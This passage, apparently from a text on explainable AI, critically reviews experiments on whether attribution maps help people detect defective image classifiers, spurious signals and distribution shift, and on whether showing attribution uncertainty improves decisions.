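If explanations did not improve people's decisions in an experiment, any of the three conditions may have failed. If the explanations were unfaithful, a better attribution method might help. If they were faithful but looked the same for right and wrong predictions, a more faithful method would not help. If they differed but readers could not interpret the difference, training the readers might help. Measuring only decisions does not show which condition failed, so it also matters whether the researchers checked the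 explanations against the model.

### Explanations from the wrong network

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether attributions reveal that a network is handling unfamiliar inputs. They computed attributions for 190 small images of clothes, first using a network trained on clothes and then using networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet.

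They compared the maps' pixel rankings using rank correlation, and their appearance using a visual similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The table compares maps from the clothes network with maps from two of the other networks. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

| Method | Digit network: visual similarity | Rank correlation | Bird-and-dog network: visual similarity | Rank correlation |
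|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

For most of the 15 methods, the maps looked fairly similar although their pixel rankings were almost unrelated. Someone who saw a map from the digit network could easily take it for a reasonable explanation of a shirt.

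For integrated gradients, part of the similarity may come from the black baseline, which hides the black background in every map. The outline of the shirt can then appear even if different parts of the shirt count for or against the prediction in each network. The baseline can't explain the similarity between plain gradient maps, because the plain gradient doesn't use one.

The maps could be faithful even though they look similar. Two networks can both respond to the shirt but use its pixels in completely different ways, which would fit the low rank correlations, and a reader could not see that difference in the maps. The researchers also did not ask people whether these maps looked alike, and a similarity of 0.70 is only moderate on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues gave in 2022.

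Separate evidence suggests that guided backpropagation is unfaithful. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in the upper layers of a trained ImageNet network with random numbers, the method's maps hardly changed. Maps that barely depend on those layers cannot show what the layers compute, and this insensitivity may also explain why the maps look alike across networks.

### Quality testers who trusted the labels

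The 2020 paper also included an experiment with 54 people from a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

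The testers rated five situations:

- a normal network trained on ten breeds;
- the same type of network with a randomised last layer;
- a network trained on random labels;
- a network trained on photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as beagles in a canyon;
- the normal network on breeds that it had not been trained to recognise.

With the unfamiliar breeds, testers declined to recommend the model, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. This is a complementary shift, so anyone who recognised the dog could reject the prediction without looking at the map. People who know enough about dogs may therefore not need an explanation. We can conclude little from this about X-rays or loan applications, where people often can't tell whether the label is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people without expertise might rely more on the maps.

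The backgrounds were a better test of the maps because the photographs shown to testers had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so testers could infer less from the labels. The table shows the paper's median ratings for three of the situations.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
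| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from attributions. This seems too negative for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. With those methods, testers' ratings of the network fell from 4 to 2 when it relied on backgrounds, and most testers said that the maps did not highlight what they had expected. With integrated gradients, though, the average rating was 2.81 for the normal network and 3.05 for the defective one, so those maps apparently didn't help testers notice the defect. We can't tell how much the maps contributed, because no group saw predictions without them and repeated canyons in the photographs may have made testers suspicious.

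The researchers did check whether attributions highlight backgrounds, but they used a different network, a small one that distinguished birds from dogs. It was 97% accurate on backgrounds without animals, so they knew it relied on backgrounds. They compared each attribution map with two reference maps, one that highlighted the whole background evenly and one that weighted the background by the same method's attribution for the scene without an animal.

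All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on the second comparison, but that comparison partly compares a method with itself. VarGrad scored 0.98 on it and only 0.08 on the first. The plain gradient and integrated gradients scored 0.62 and 0.70 on the first, which is some evidence that they reflected the network's reliance on backgrounds. We don't have the same check for the dog-breed network, so we can't tell whether testers misread good maps or were given poor ones.

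### Looking for a signal nobody has named

People who know about a hospital tag can look for it. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each set, they added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children before puberty.

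They then added the signal to test images of other classes, which breaks the pattern in the training data. They counted a network as relying on the signal if this changed its prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal networks, for which this happened less than 10% of the time with any of the three signals. Because they knew which networks used the tag, they could check the explanations directly.

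The table shows how closely each method's map of a tagged image resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A useful method should score high when the network relies on the tag and low when it doesn't.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
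| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but often also when it didn't. For dogs, the plain gradient's maps resembled the ideal tag map slightly more for the normal network than for the defective one. Some of this highlighting could be faithful, because a tag can affect a network's output without changing its predicted class. But a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network depends on it. A better check is to remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

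Background blur was harder to find, even for someone who knew about it. On hand X-rays, the four methods scored only 0.13 to 0.21 for networks that relied on the blur.

The researchers imitated a reader who does not know about the signal by explaining images without it and comparing the maps from defective and normal networks. They reason that if the maps look alike, they won't alert the reader to the defect. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. The lower values are weak similarities on the paper's scale, so it seems those methods could help a reader detect the defect. However, two normal networks with different random seeds might differ just as much, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

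No attribution method can faithfully highlight a tag in an X-ray that has none. Someone who audits the network at a hospital without tags will see ordinary-looking maps, and the problem will appear only when tagged X-rays arrive. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise computing attributions on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with it.

They tested this on people too. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three explanations:

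- SmoothGrad maps;
- TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as floppy ears;
- the training images with the greatest influence on the prediction.

The table shows median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
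| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about possible signals clearly rejected the defective model. This is unsurprising, since TCAV gives a direct score for a suspicious concept once someone thinks to test it.

SmoothGrad was still of some use. Even among people who had not been told about spurious signals, it lowered the defective model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4. The influential training images lowered these people's ratings of both models, so the images seem to have made them more cautious in general.

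This study measured both the explanations and the decisions, so it gives more evidence about why people did not reject the defective model. On tagged dogs, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 for normal ones. If participants saw similarly close maps, the second condition was largely unmet, and telling them about spurious signals could not make up for that.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing unknown signals. It proposes a score for comparing how well they do this. Such a score can show that the explanations contain the information, but not that a person will notice it.

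### Decisions about young defendants and short biographies

In the dog-breed studies, people judged a whole model. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had participants decide individual cases with a model's help. The three tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and guess a person's profession from a short biography.

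The researchers created a related shift in each task. They trained the two models of defendants only on people aged at least 25 or 26 and used younger defendants as the shifted cases. They trained the biography model on texts of at least 281 characters and used shorter texts as the shifted cases. The table shows how often the models and unaided people were right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the two tasks about defendants.

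| Task | Ordinary: model | Ordinary: people | Shifted: model | Shifted: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Each task had 1,296 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They judged ten ordinary and ten shifted cases each, after a short training phase. The researchers divided them equally among six conditions:

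| Help during training | Help during the decisions |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

Static help was the model's prediction with the important features highlighted. Interactive help also let people change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed.

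People with help were significantly less accurate than the model alone on ordinary cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on shifted cases. People with help sometimes did slightly better than the model on cases about defendants, but none of these differences was significant, and they still did worse on cases about biographies. The smaller gap is not evidence that the explanations became more useful, because the model's accuracy had fallen.

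Liu and colleagues also found that people's answers in the release task matched the model's wrong predictions less often on shifted cases. They suggest that people may be better at spotting the model's mistakes on these cases. But matches dropped in all six conditions, including the one in which people never saw a prediction, so at least part of the drop comes from people and the model judging young defendants differently.

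Seeing the model's predictions with highlights while deciding made people more accurate on the biographies, with one exception among the shifted comparisons, but not on the defendants. It also generally made them agree with more of the model's wrong predictions. No group saw predictions without highlights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the highlights from that of the predictions. Interactive help made people no more accurate than static help, but they found it more useful in both tasks about defendants, so their opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to whether it helped them.

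Liu and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, but the highlights should have been close to faithful because they came from the weights of a linear model. The other two conditions are more likely to have failed. In the release task, the researchers kept only defendants whose records were identical to those of at least two others. The model gave defendants with identical records the same prediction and the same highlights. When their outcomes differed, it was right about some and wrong about others, and readers could not have used the highlights to tell which predictions were right.

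Interviews with 15 people before the main experiment suggest that readers also had trouble judging the evidence. One participant overruled the model because it linked drug offences to breaking the terms of release, which the participant considered a minor matter. Another could not see why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms. If these associations are real, a faithful explanation can lead people to reject a correct prediction.

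The kind of shift affects whether a reader's knowledge still applies. Chiang and Yin's *You’d Better Stop!* is about people's reliance on models under covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same. A radiologist's knowledge of arthritis still applies if a hospital starts seeing more elderly patients. If the relationship changes, as when a new law alters the penalty for missing a court date, an experienced reader may judge the explanation by a relationship that no longer holds.

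### Showing uncertainty in the scores

A system could show how uncertain each attribution score is instead of withholding an uncertain explanation. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested this with a model that rates wines from 0 to 100 using five chemical measurements, some of them uncertain. The researchers varied the uncertain measurements at random, recalculated the attributions and displayed the range of each attribution score.

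They also tried an alternative that reduces the scores of uncertain features and gives more weight to others. For example, if the alcohol reading is unreliable, the system can lower the score for alcohol and raise the one for sulphates. A third version did this and also displayed the remaining uncertainty.

In the main experiment, 147 people from Mechanical Turk completed the task, and the analysis included 131 of them. Each person used two of five displays, chosen at random, and decided whether to accept or reject 15 wines with each. The five displays were the three new versions, ordinary attributions, and no attributions.

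Showing the uncertainty increased the average time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds compared with ordinary attributions, without significantly improving decisions or trust. Reducing the scores of uncertain features raised the number of correct decisions from 12.6 to about 13.9 out of 15 without significantly increasing the time taken. It also raised trust in the system from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". Combining the two methods raised trust by a similar amount but did not significantly increase the number of correct decisions.

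Interviews with 12 other people show that an uncertainty range can backfire by giving someone a reason to keep their own view, whether or not it is correct. One woman thought a wine's low level of vinegar taint should count in its favour, but the system gave that level a score of −0.1. When she saw that the score could vary by 1.0, she added 1 to her estimate of the wine's quality.

In a simulation, Wang and colleagues also found that reducing the scores of uncertain features made the explanation more faithful to the model on average, across the readings that noisy instruments might have produced. The explanation may still be unfaithful for the reading the model received. One interview participant saw alcohol's score change from −6.1 to −0.1. If the model had rated the wine low because of its alcohol reading, the participant couldn't have learned that from the second score.

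The gain in trust may not be desirable on shifted cases either. The researchers deliberately chose wines on which the system did well, so following it more closely was usually a good idea. If its accuracy had fallen, the same increase in trust could have led to more wrong decisions.

The uncertainty they displayed also came from noisy measurements, not from a lack of training data. The seller of the farmhouse in earlier sections may know its floor area and distance from the station exactly. This kind of display would then show no uncertainty, even if models from different training runs split the predicted price between the two features very differently.
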